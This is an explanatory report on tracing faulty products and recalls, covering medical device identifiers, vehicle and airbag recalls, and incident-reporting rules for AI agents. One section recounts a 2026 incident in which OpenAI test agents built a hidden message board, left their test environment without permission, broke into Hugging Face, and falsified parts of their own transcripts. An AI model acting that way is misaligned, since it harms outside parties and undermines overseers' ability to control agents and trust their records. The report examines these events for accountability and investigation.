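Research projects provide some evidence that recorded UDIs save time. The centre that runs the FDA's data network sponsored 21 pilot projects to test whether ordinary health data could be used to study devices, and hired the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to review them. RAND found that projects using records without UDIs took significantly longer to identify patients with a particular device, and some could not find enough patients to continue. GAO, which cites this review, does not say how much longer they took. Hospitals face the same task in a recall, when they must find everyone with a certain device. However, hospitals that record UDIs may also keep better records in general, which would exaggerate the benefit.

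Evidence from real recalls is more limited. In a 2023 handbook that encourages hospitals to adopt UDIs, a provider that used them in recalls said it identified devices and patients faster, with more certainty and with much less staff effort. This is plausible, since the alternative can mean reading hundreds of patient records by hand. However, this is one provider's testimony in a handbook that the FDA helped to fund, and it doesn't establish how many affected patients the provider missed or whether anyone received treatment sooner.

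A Chinese study compared 7,745 records of medical supplies under traditional management with 7,932 under a new system based on UDIs. It reported broader benefits under the new system: more efficient dispensing, less waste and fewer adverse events. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) count the study among the strongest evidence in their review, *Research on the construction of a digital medical consumables asset management system*. But the new system changed how staff handled supplies from start to finish, so the improvement may not have come from the codes. None of the reported results concern recalls.

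### Two kinds of implant in one health system

The VHA treats heart implants and artificial joints differently, which allows a comparison within one organisation. For GAO's *Veterans Health Care* (2024), auditors asked four VHA medical centres about four heart devices and four orthopaedic devices with known safety problems.

The centres could generally identify the patients with the heart devices. When a patient receives a pacemaker or similar device, VHA policy requires staff to enter the patient in a national database, which covers about 50,000 devices. The programme that runs the database checks regularly for incomplete entries and follows up on them.

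The centres could not do the same for the orthopaedic devices. No policy required them to list these patients anywhere except in the patients' own medical records. A clinician explained that staff would have to pull every file for that type of operation from the relevant period and read each one. The national surgery office could not help because it had no database of its own and no access to the patients' data.

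The label probably doesn't explain the difference, because the UDI rule covers both kinds of implant. GAO attributes the difference largely to policy. Record-keeping may also have been easier for the heart programme, because its cardiologists monitor the devices after surgery and so have a reason to keep the list current, whereas a patient with a good artificial hip may not see the surgeon for years. Four centres can't represent all 172 in the system, though the national offices gave the auditors a similar account.

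Three years earlier, Giori and colleagues had extracted most of the part numbers for hip implants from the same health system's records, at least for recent operations. But nobody had turned such a search into a regular service that a medical centre could use in a recall. From 2017 to 2020, the VHA's patient safety centre asked for money to build an implant registry with an alert system, then stopped asking because of other priorities.

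GAO recommended that the VHA require tracking of orthopaedic implants and look for similar gaps in other specialties. The VHA agreed to both. In April 2025, it was finalising changes to its policy and aimed to finish by that September, but GAO still lists both recommendations as open. The VHA already requires tracking of implants made of human or animal tissue, and one official told the auditors that a medical centre was using its system for these to track metal and plastic implants too, before a policy required it.

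### When the insurance code is too broad

Almost everyone in South Korea has national health insurance, and hospitals use the same set of codes for their claims. In *Preliminary feasibility assessment of CDM-based active surveillance*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2021) tested at their own hospital whether these codes could substitute for UDIs, using 155 devices that had caused harm or might do so.

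Only 91 of the devices had claim codes. For 41 of these, the nursing record of the operation also contained the barcode data. Another ten devices appeared by model name in the system that stores medical images, while for 54 there was no direct record of which device the hospital had used. In 13 of those 54 cases, staff had given the device their own number but reused it for the replacement without noting the change, so anyone reading the record later would mistake the two devices for one.

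The claim codes also grouped different products together. A single code could match up to 104 UDIs. One code for ceramic hip balls covered 39 models, six of which were adapter sleeves rather than balls.

A later Korean evaluation found the same problem nationwide. Wan and colleagues report that only 36% of 1,979,655 registered UDIs belonged to products classified as covered by insurance, and only 33% of 42,171 claim codes had any registered UDI. The average was 53 UDIs per claim code.

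This makes it harder to notice a fault as well as to find the patients. Suppose that 53 equally common products share a code, and that one of them fails in 10% of patients while each of the others fails in 1%. The failure rate for the whole code is

(10% + 52 × 1%) / 53 ≈ 1.2%

An analyst who can see only the claim code would probably overlook such a small increase. If the manufacturer found the fault, a hospital searching by claim code would have to contact about 53 patients for each one who had the faulty product.

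Korea requires hospitals to document the UDIs of implants, but in 2025 these records were still not routinely reaching the databases that researchers use, according to *Exploring the Possibility of Medical Device Surveillance in Patients on Peritoneal Dialysis*. Hospitals can therefore comply with the rule without their records reaching researchers.

### Europe's late database

Unlike the American rule, the European Union's 2017 device regulation requires hospitals to store the UDIs of the highest-risk implants, preferably electronically. The central database, EUDAMED, was meant to start in 2020, but registering devices in it became compulsory only in May 2026, and manufacturers had until late November to add products already on sale.

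This is too recent to show whether EUDAMED improves recalls. RAPS's *MDCG* reported that in 2026 the EU's coordination group for medical devices called for better standardisation of the codes that manufacturers and distributors use, and said that only manufacturers should assign the part that identifies the model. If a distributor assigns its own code to a product, a search for the manufacturer's code could miss some of the stock. Like the American database, EUDAMED lists products but not the patients who have them, so hospitals still need their own records.

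### What agents send and what services keep

In a system for tracking agents, websites, banks and employers would have the role that hospitals have for medical devices. A provider can give its agent an identifier, but the organizations the agent deals with have to record it.

Many agents do not identify themselves. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey by Staufer and colleagues of the public documentation for 30 prominent agents, found that 21 had no documented default for disclosing that they are AI. Some were designed to look like a person using a browser. ChatGPT's agent, by contrast, signed its web requests so that websites could check that they came from OpenAI. The survey counted products, so it does not show what share of agents' traffic is identifiable. An agent might also identify itself even if its documentation does not mention this.

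It is even less clear how often services keep what agents send. Even a complete log may not show which agent acted, because agents often use a shared API key or an employee's login.

Web servers commonly log a line of text that the visitor's software sends to identify itself. But an agent that works through Chrome may send the same line as a person using Chrome, and any program can send a false one. A signature would be better evidence, but common log formats omit it by default. A website could therefore verify an agent's signature, let the agent in and keep no record of which agent it was.

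A record can also be too vague to be useful. If a bank noted only "AI agent" beside a payment, it could not tell which agent was involved, much like a Korean insurer whose code covers 53 products. If it noted the product but not the release, it could not separate payments made with Marlow's faulty Prompt 2 from earlier ones. The American compromise on claims has a similar gap because it left out the lot number. A bank whose payment system has no field for agents might put the identifier in a free-text reference, where typing errors and different formats would make it hard to search, as they did in the records of veterans' hip implants.

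Services differ in how much they gain from recording agents' identifiers. A bank that may have to refund a fraudulent payment has a good reason to record which agent sent it, while a news site that an agent reads briefly has almost none. Without a requirement, services will probably record agents as unevenly as American hospitals record implants, which they do more carefully for heart valves than for mesh. The new Medicare measure suggests that the requirement may best come from a body that already has power over the service, such as a bank's supervisor or a card network, rather than from the body that issues the identifiers.

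### Records without a nurse

The comparison with hospitals is too pessimistic in one important respect, because software can record an agent's identifier automatically. In an operating room, someone has to scan the device during surgery. A service that checks an agent's credential already has the identifier in memory and can save it with the transaction, with almost no extra work and no typing errors. If the makers of widely used payment or web server software turned this on by default, thousands of services would start keeping records without training any staff.

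Automatic logging would still record only what the agent sends. If agents identified themselves in 60% of their interactions, an investigator could not trace the other 40%, even with perfect logging.

Evidence also disappears sooner with agents than with implants. An artificial hip stays in the patient, so a doctor who finds no record can at least take an X-ray or, if necessary, operate. An instance of an agent may exist for only a few minutes, and nobody can examine it afterwards. If a service deletes its logs after 90 days and a fault is discovered after six months, the evidence is gone. Keeping logs longer would help, but it would also preserve a detailed history of what people asked their agents to do. A service could limit this by keeping the identifier, release and time of each transaction for several years and deleting the content sooner.

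The provider of a hosted agent can log which services each instance contacted, which gives it a second source of information that hip manufacturers don't have. After a fault, it could use this log to warn those services, even if they kept no records of their own. The provider would have to log the agent's actions as well as the model's answers, and its customers would have to accept that it holds such a list. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own laptop can turn off logging or delete the files, so the service's log may be the only record that the agent contacted it.

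## From incident reports to a recall decision

Suppose a supplier notices that a customer's agent has paid the same invoice twice. The supplier returns the money and logs the agent's identifier and release, but doesn't report the error to anyone. Forty other businesses may have done the same that month. Each has a good record of its own case, but nobody has combined the records, so the provider keeps shipping the faulty release.

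### From single reports to a finding of defect

Suppose a provider sells an invoice-paying agent to several hundred companies. Most of them use the old release, and a few have installed a new one. Over a month, customers report 50 wrong payments. Each report has to name the product and the release, because "the payment agent made a mistake" could refer to either one. Someone then has to group the reports by release and type of mistake, and remove duplicates, since a company and its bank may both report the same payment. The result might look like this:

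| Release | Payments made | Reports | Reports per 1,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 200,000 | 40 | 0.2 |
| New | 5,000 | 10 | 2 |

The new release looks ten times worse than the old one when the provider compares reports per unit of use. The old release has four times as many reports in total, so anyone who saw only that count would suspect it instead.

The provider also has to consider how often people report the mistakes they see:

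reports = uses × fault rate × share of faults reported

If the new release's customers report every wrong payment and the old release's customers report only one in ten, the two releases are equally bad when the new one has ten times as many reports per payment.

Chance is a less likely explanation here. At the old release's rate, 5,000 payments would produce one report on average. If mistakes occur independently, the probability of ten or more reports is about one in nine million. But the probability of two or more is 26%, so the provider could have concluded very little after the second report. While it waited for the other eight, the agent made more wrong payments.

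The provider of a hosted agent can count the agent's payments. Nobody can count them for an open-weight model that people run on their own machines, so even a complete set of incident reports would not give an incident rate.

A real difference in rates still doesn't establish the cause. Perhaps the companies that installed the new release also have messier invoices. The provider could run the same invoices through both releases, or move some customers back to the old one and see whether the mistakes stop. Then someone has to decide whether the fault is serious enough to withdraw the release, and that person often works for the company that would pay for the withdrawal.

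### Who finds the faults in medical devices

American manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report to the FDA deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that involve medical devices. Doctors and patients may also send reports. FDA officials told Congress's auditors that they receive and review 2 to 4 million of these adverse event reports a year.

Few U.S. medical device recalls begin with the FDA finding a problem. GAO's audit *Medical Device Recalls* (December 2025) counted 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers identified the problem in 3,788 of them, or 96%. The FDA identified it in another 145 and formally requested one recall.

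These figures count only faults that led to a recall, so they do not mean that manufacturers find 96% of dangerous faults. They leave out faults that neither the manufacturer nor the FDA has noticed, and faults that the manufacturer knows about but has kept to itself.

In one such case from the audit, an FDA investigator visiting a factory in 2023 learned that a blanket for warming patients with hypothermia had overheated and burned people's skin. The law required the manufacturer to report the burns, but it had not done so and had no proper procedure for reporting them. Searching the adverse event database therefore could not have turned up the missing reports. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the manufacturer began a recall that December.

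The FDA can order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm or death, but it must first order the manufacturer to stop distributing the device and offer the manufacturer a hearing. It has used this power four times since Congress granted it in 1990, for a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution, and not since 1992. The threat of an order may help persuade manufacturers to recall devices voluntarily, although these numbers don't measure how often it does.

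A voluntary recall gives the manufacturer a lot of control over the remedy. The FDA can recommend changes to the plan but cannot enforce them without starting the slower mandatory procedure. In one case, a manufacturer wanted to rewrite a device's instructions, while the FDA thought the device should be removed. The manufacturer accepted the FDA's position after emails and several conference calls.

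The first remedy can also be too weak. In 2022, the FDA warned doctors about a silicone breathing tube that could block a patient's airway, and the manufacturer issued new advice two days later. In July 2024, after 77 complaints over four years, some involving deaths, the manufacturer told customers to stop using the tube and remove it. The judgement about how much had to be done changed, although everyone had known for two years which product was involved.

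### How device recalls end

A manufacturer calls a recall complete when it has recovered or corrected all the devices it can reasonably expect to. The FDA then checks the work and formally terminates the recall if it agrees that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts.

When GAO examined the data, 2,433 of the 3,934 recalls, or 62%, were ongoing. Many of these were simply recent, since nearly two thirds had started in the last two of the five years. The FDA had terminated 1,408 recalls. Manufacturers considered the remaining 93 complete, but the FDA had not yet terminated them.

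The FDA aims to terminate a recall within three months of completion, and it missed this target 74% of the time. That percentage appears to be based on the 1,408 terminated recalls, which would mean about 1,040 were terminated late. The auditors counted three months as 90 business days, which is more than four calendar months, so the test was fairly lenient. For the most dangerous class of recall, the wait averaged 263 business days, about a year.

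When a recall is closed late, the manufacturer may have finished the repairs long before. The delay can still cause harm if patients avoid a useful device because its recall looks open. One trade association raised this concern with the auditors.

More seriously, nobody may have checked the repairs. Officials said they often skip both reviewing manufacturers' progress reports and making in-person audit checks because they do not have enough staff. These checks establish whether hospitals and patients received the notice and followed it. The responsible office was hiring three more people and had contracted for a fourth, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the hiring, and the contract was cancelled. GAO recommended that the health department work out how many staff the FDA needs for recalls and whether the FDA needs more power over manufacturers' plans. GAO lists both recommendations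 as open.

A regulator for AI agents could reach the same limit sooner, because agents can generate incident reports automatically and in far greater numbers than hospitals can. People would still have to decide which reports matter and check that the remedy worked.

### What Philips knew about its breathing machines

Philips sold breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea, whose airways close repeatedly during the night. The machines contained foam to reduce noise. In June 2021, the company recalled millions of them because the foam could break down and users might inhale the particles or gases. Philips knew which models contained the foam, and each machine had a serial number, so the company could easily identify the affected machines.

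The company had been receiving complaints about the foam for years. FDA inspectors found later in 2021 that it had known of the problem since at least 2015 and had not investigated it adequately. In 2023, ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported that Philips had withheld more than 3,700 complaints from the FDA over 11 years. Philips replied that it had assessed complaints case by case. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one, but the manufacturer itself first judges whether a complaint qualifies.

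According to the FDA, Philips sent it only 30 reports linked to the foam between 2011 and April 2021. Over the next two and a half years, the agency received more than 116,000. The increase reflected a jump in the share of faults reported, a term in the formula above, rather than machines becoming thousands of times more dangerous. The recall had led Philips to go back through its complaints and prompted users to report problems they might otherwise have attributed to something else. GAO notes that the FDA received over 500 reports of deaths associated with the machines after 2021, though such a report does not establish that the machine caused the death.

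Better identifiers would not have made Philips forward the complaints. They might have helped an outsider notice the problem if hospitals or insurers had recorded which machine each patient used and compared patients' illnesses across machines, but American health care mostly lacks such records.

The recall is counted as voluntary in the statistics, but the dispute over what Philips had to do continued afterward. In March 2022, the FDA ordered the company to improve its notices to patients, because many had not heard about the danger. In April 2024, a court approved an agreement that restricted Philips's sales of new breathing machines in the United States until it met a list of conditions.

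### Crash reports from automated vehicles

NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, gives makers of automated vehicles less discretion over what to report. Under its Standing General Order on Crash Reporting, first issued in 2021, named manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes whether or not they think their software was at fault. The order covers automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises.

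The current version took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the company must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needs towing, and must include less serious crashes with more than $1,000 of damage in a monthly report. The consumer group Consumer Reports objected that companies no longer have to report a crash involving a Level 2 system if towing is the only trigger.

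The 30-second rule is useful because drivers and software often hand over control just before an impact. Without it, a company could leave out a crash because the system had switched itself off a second earlier.

NHTSA's form has fields for the VIN and the version of the driving system, so the agency can group crashes by software release. Outsiders often cannot, because companies may ask NHTSA to keep the version confidential. NHTSA also warns that the totals in some of its public charts exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies may report the same crash with different details. The order does not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so readers cannot tell from crash counts alone whose system is safer.

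NHTSA has used the reports to open investigations. In October 2024, it opened one into about 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or dust while the company's Full Self-Driving software, a Level 2 system, was in use. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Four crashes were too few to establish a rate for that many vehicles, but they had enough in common to suggest that they may have happened because the software did not detect when visibility was too poor for its cameras.

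The order also lets NHTSA act against a company that leaves an important fact out of its reports. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, the part of the crash that revealed a software fault. Cruise recalled its cars that November and agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty over the reports.

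However, crash reports reveal only some faults. The order does not cover a Waymo car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, so the Austin school district had to document those incidents itself.

### Reporting duties for AI

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the system for medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must report a "serious incident" to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it, or 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious damage to property or the environment and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A company that uses the system and notices such an incident must tell the provider immediately.

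The Act also requires a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. After receiving a report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a recall. While investigating, the provider must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the incident's cause. This safeguard is important for software because an overnight update could both fix a fault and remove the best evidence of it.

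Few agents will be subject to these duties soon, because the duties apply only to high-risk systems, and most of those have until December 2027 to comply under the agreed delay. Under a separate duty, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model.

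California and New York regulate developers of "frontier" models, which both states define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

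AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) require the same four items in an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Neither requires the report to identify the model version, deployment or instance. A developer could name the version in its description, but officials could not rely on this to group reports by version.

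| Rule | Usual deadline | Identifying details required |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | 30 days for manufacturers | Model, and lot, serial number or UDI if known |
| NHTSA crash order | 5 days for serious crashes | VIN and version of the driving system |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | None listed in the incident article, which leaves details to guidance |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | None |
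| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | None |

The state laws were written for rare disasters, which may explain why the form is short. If one model had contributed to the deaths of fifty people, officials would hardly need a version field to start investigating. But a recall ideally starts with the minor incidents that come before a disaster, and reports of these are useful only if someone can see that they involve the same product. The reporting sections of the state laws also do not require the developer to correct the fault, and they do not allow the office that receives the report to order a recall.

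Developers may not have to report even an incident as large as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, which share a definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident in that definition require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires that the model deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

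At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a California official said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI and outside investigators published their main findings on 26 August, including evidence that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. That evidence strengthens the case that the models used deception, although the agents were trying to fool the scoring of a test, and a lawyer could still argue about the risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether such conditions hold until someone has investigated, while a report is meant to start an investigation. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law.

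### Tracing the agents that attacked Hugging Face

Before the break-in, two parts of OpenAI each had evidence of the same problem, but nobody connected it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal software service, and the security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or what it meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company resumed its tests, and within days the agents had a new message board.

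Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because its monitoring software linked several suspicious signals. The company used an AI model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, which took hours rather than the usual days. From the log, it could work out the order of events and which credentials the attacker had touched, but not whose agent had carried out the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether it was a hosted or an open-weight one.

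The answer came from OpenAI's own records. On 19 July, a security alert flagged unusual use of credentials inside the company. Staff traced this to the agents under test, connected them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, and announced it on 21 July. The attribution therefore depended on OpenAI discovering that its own agents were responsible and being willing to admit it. If someone had run an open-weight model on rented machines, there might have been no second set of records and nobody to come forward.

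OpenAI (2026) at first attributed the attack to both GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model. In its August account, it attributed the attack mainly to the unreleased research model and to a lesser extent to GPT-5.6 Sol. This distinction would matter in a recall, because customers were using GPT-5.6 Sol but not the unreleased model.

Working out what each instance did took far more effort. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their main sources, a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They could link a message to an agent by finding the transcript in which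 the agent had written it.

The agents had chosen their own names on the board, which caused confusion. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a project stage and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A later agent with the same task used a variant of the name to distinguish itself from the first. A self-chosen name is a useful clue for an investigator, but another agent can use it too.

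To test how complete their records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, most transcripts were missing small pieces and did not include the times of individual actions. The investigators estimated those times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.

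About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small, easily spotted experiments, but METR could not rule out that an agent had altered its records more successfully. An investigator can trust a log more if the agent cannot write to it. This was another reason Hugging Face's log was valuable, since a different company had kept it.

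The material was far too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found that it often made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied, but were not confident they would have noticed. They also depended on OpenAI for the transcripts, and had agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or its own investigation had worked.

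Instance identifiers would have saved the investigators some of this work, particularly if OpenAI had attached one to every message and action in a log outside the agents' control. Hugging Face would probably not have received the identifiers, because the agents left the test environment by a route OpenAI didn't know about and so bypassed any identifier added at its normal internet connection.

Stopping the model also made it harder to study. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it, so the investigators could not run it themselves. According to The Decoder, METR argues that outsiders need to run every model involved to find the cause of such behaviour. A regulator could require developers to keep withdrawn models in a secure facility where approved investigators can test them.

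California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Neither figure shows whether OpenAI's agents are more dangerous than a competitor's, because that comparison would require a shared definition of an incident and the number of test runs at each company.

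OpenAI decided to deactivate the model without an order from a regulator. Manufacturers make the same decision themselves in nearly all recalls of medical devices. Four months after the attack, California is asking a court to order further changes.

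## How many recalled vehicles are repaired

More than a third of recalled vehicles in the United States still have the defect over a year after the repair becomes available. OpenAI could deactivate its research model on its own computers, but a carmaker has to find each owner and persuade them to visit a dealer. Conditions for a recall are still better for cars than for most physical products, because every car has a VIN, the law requires owners to register their cars, and the repair is free.

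### From the defect report to the last count

NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) and GAO's *Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024) set out the American procedure:

1. The manufacturer, or occasionally NHTSA, determines that a vehicle has a safety defect. The manufacturer then has five working days to file its defect report with NHTSA.
2. The manufacturer drafts a letter to owners, which NHTSA reviews. It must describe the defect clearly and assess the risk.
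3. Within 60 days of filing its report, the manufacturer mails the letter to every registered owner it can find. If the repair isn't ready, it sends an interim letter and writes again later.
4. The owner makes an appointment with one of the brand's dealers, who does the repair for free.
5. The manufacturer reports its progress to NHTSA for eight consecutive quarters and then once a year for three years.

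NHTSA can ask or order a manufacturer to write to owners again, but no federal law requires private owners to have the repair done. Dealers may not sell a new car with an unrepaired recall, and rental companies may not rent out a car that has one. Dealers may sell used cars with unrepaired recalls, so a defective car can pass through several owners without anyone breaking the law.

### Calculating the completion rate

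The progress reports give the number of vehicles repaired, the number inspected and found not to need a repair, and the number exported, stolen, scrapped or out of reach for other reasons. From these, NHTSA calculates

completion rate = vehicles remedied / (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

Vehicles that passed inspection count as remedied. To combine several recalls, NHTSA weights each one by its size. In 2020, Fiat Chrysler reached 100% on a recall of roughly 700 vehicles and 86% on one of roughly 3,000. Together that makes

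(700 + 0.86 × 3,000) / 3,700 ≈ 89%

A simple average of the two rates would be 93%. The weighting matters because recalls vary widely in size. More than a quarter of the recalls NHTSA studied involved fewer than 600 vehicles, and the largest involved over 5 million.

A recall's completion rate can rise without any more repairs. If a manufacturer recalls 1,000 cars and repairs 600, the rate is 60%. If it then lists 200 of the unrepaired cars as scrapped, they are subtracted from the total, and the rate becomes 600/800, or 75%. This is correct if the cars were scrapped, but state records on scrapping are inconsistent. According to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), some vehicles still on the road are labelled as unreachable, and one party it consulted put the share as high as 50%. NHTSA cannot independently verify how many vehicles a manufacturer has repaired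 or how many it should have subtracted.

### Three thousand recalls

For its 2025 study, NHTSA examined 3,297 recalls of cars and light trucks that began between 2010 and 2022. It used the count from each recall's fifth quarterly report, so that manufacturers that reported for longer would not appear to have higher completion rates. By then, 61% of the vehicles recalled by major manufacturers had received the remedy. The annual figure ranged from 52% for recalls begun in 2015 to 69% for those begun in 2022. NHTSA's 2026 report to Congress gives an average of 65.8% for vehicle recalls from 2012 to 2022.

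Age made a large difference in the recalls of 2018 to 2022:

| Age of the oldest vehicle in the recall | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| 0–3 years | 84.1% |
| 4–9 years | 62.6% |
| 10 years or more | 34.2% |

An earlier file of the same study, NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), lists the last two rows in the wrong order and gives different figures for the effect of delays. The rates by model year, which are the same in both files, support the order shown here.

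Even 34.2% probably overstates the rate for the oldest cars. Manufacturers report one total for each recall, not broken down by model year, so NHTSA classifies the whole recall by its oldest vehicle. A recall of 100,000 cars from 2014 and 2015 is classified as 2014 even if 99,000 of them are from 2015. Any newer cars in the bottom row's recalls raise its rate, because their owners are more likely to bring them in for repair.

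Completion rates are also lower when the repair is delayed. About 67% of vehicles were repaired when the manufacturer could offer the repair within 60 days of its defect report, compared with about 45% when owners had to wait more than a year (the longest wait was 911 days). These figures do not isolate the effect of waiting, because some of the largest recalls involved both old cars and unavailable parts. However, when NHTSA tested 13 possible factors in a statistical model, the three that best predicted the completion rate were delay, vehicle age and manufacturer.

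The model's predictions came within 10 percentage points of the true rate for only 61% of the recalls, so factors outside the model cause much of the variation. NHTSA has no data on owners' incomes or where they live, and it does not grade recalls by danger. It tried to judge danger from words such as "crash" and "fire" in the recall description, but a recall for a misprinted tyre-pressure label may also mention a crash. A 60% completion rate therefore doesn't show whether the unrepaired 40% have a misprinted label or a defect that could start a fire.

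### Why owners do not come in

The owner of a new car usually takes it to the brand's dealer for servicing and warranty work. The dealer has the owner's phone number and can do a recall repair during the same visit. After a few years the warranty runs out, the owner sells the car, and the next owner takes it to an independent garage. These garages regularly see about 90% of vehicles, according to NHTSA, but have no duty to check for recalls.

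Manufacturers buy most of their owner data from companies that compile state registration records. In older recalls, up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles change owner or address each year. *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2018), written by the independent monitor of those recalls, reports on door-to-door visits to owners of older cars in Houston and South Florida. Nearly 50% of the registration records did not identify the right owner. In 80% of those cases the car had a new owner, and in the rest the owner had moved.

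The share of all recall letters that go astray can be lower than half. Suppose a manufacturer recalls 1,000 cars and has the right address for 800 of the owners. If 75% of those owners respond and nobody else does, dealers repair 600 cars. The manufacturer has a wrong address for 200 of the remaining 400 owners, so the error rate has risen from 20% to 50% although the records haven't changed. Because the owners who are easy to find leave the list first, sending the same letter again leads to fewer and fewer repairs.

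Many owners who receive a letter ignore it. GAO reviewed the research and interviewed 27 organisations. It lists convenience, how dangerous the owner thinks the defect is, awareness of the recall, the availability of parts and the car's age among the main influences on whether owners get the repair done. In the monitor's 2018 survey, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their reason for not having the repair done. A family with one car may have no way to get to work while it is at the dealer's. Some owners suspect that the letter is a scam, or that the dealer will try to sell them other repairs.

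Some owners misjudge the danger. Takata's airbags could explode and throw metal into the car, but some people in focus groups thought the airbags might just fail to inflate, or that a seat belt would keep them safe. Owners who respond promptly may not try again if the dealer has no parts.

### The Takata airbags

An airbag inflator is a metal canister of propellant, a chemical that burns in a crash and fills the bag with gas. Takata, a Japanese supplier, used a form of ammonium nitrate that degrades over years of heat and humidity. The degraded propellant can burn so fast that the canister bursts and sprays metal fragments through the bag. The earliest American death listed in *The State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2017) happened in May 2009, after an 18-year-old's Honda bumped another car in a parking lot. By September 2023, the inflators had killed 27 people in the United States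 and injured more than 400, according to GAO.

As the cars aged, their inflators became more dangerous and their owners harder to trace. Nineteen manufacturers had installed the inflators in more than 200 models, and an inflator made for one model generally did not fit another. Suppliers had to set up and test new production lines for cars that were ten years old or more. Meanwhile, some manufacturers warned owners about the airbags by letter but told them that parts were not yet available.

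By November 2015, the manufacturer furthest along had repaired 41% of its affected vehicles. The next had repaired 22%, and several had repaired less than 10%, some because they had only just begun. NHTSA then ordered a joint programme, the first of its kind, and required Takata to pay for an independent monitor.

The programme put vehicles into priority groups by age, climate and whether the inflator was on the driver's or passenger's side, so that scarce parts went to the most dangerous cars first. In one class of cars, tests suggested that an inflator had at least a 50% chance of exploding if it went off. Manufacturers had to certify by set dates that they had enough parts for each group. From December 2016, they also had to plan to meet repair targets for the later groups, rising from 15% of vehicles by the end of the first quarter and 40% by the end of the second to 100% by the end of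 the tenth.

Some cars received a new inflator with the same propellant as a temporary repair. It was safe at first because it had not yet been through years of heat and humidity, but about 4.1 million vehicles would need another recall to replace it.

Manufacturers now had to contact owners at least once a month until the repair was done, rather than send a single letter, and the monitor reviewed the messages in advance. He recommended postcards, calls, texts and emails in English and Spanish, with a picture of the owner's model and words such as "kill" in bold. He advised against reassuring owners, for example by saying that no inflator had yet exploded in that brand's cars.

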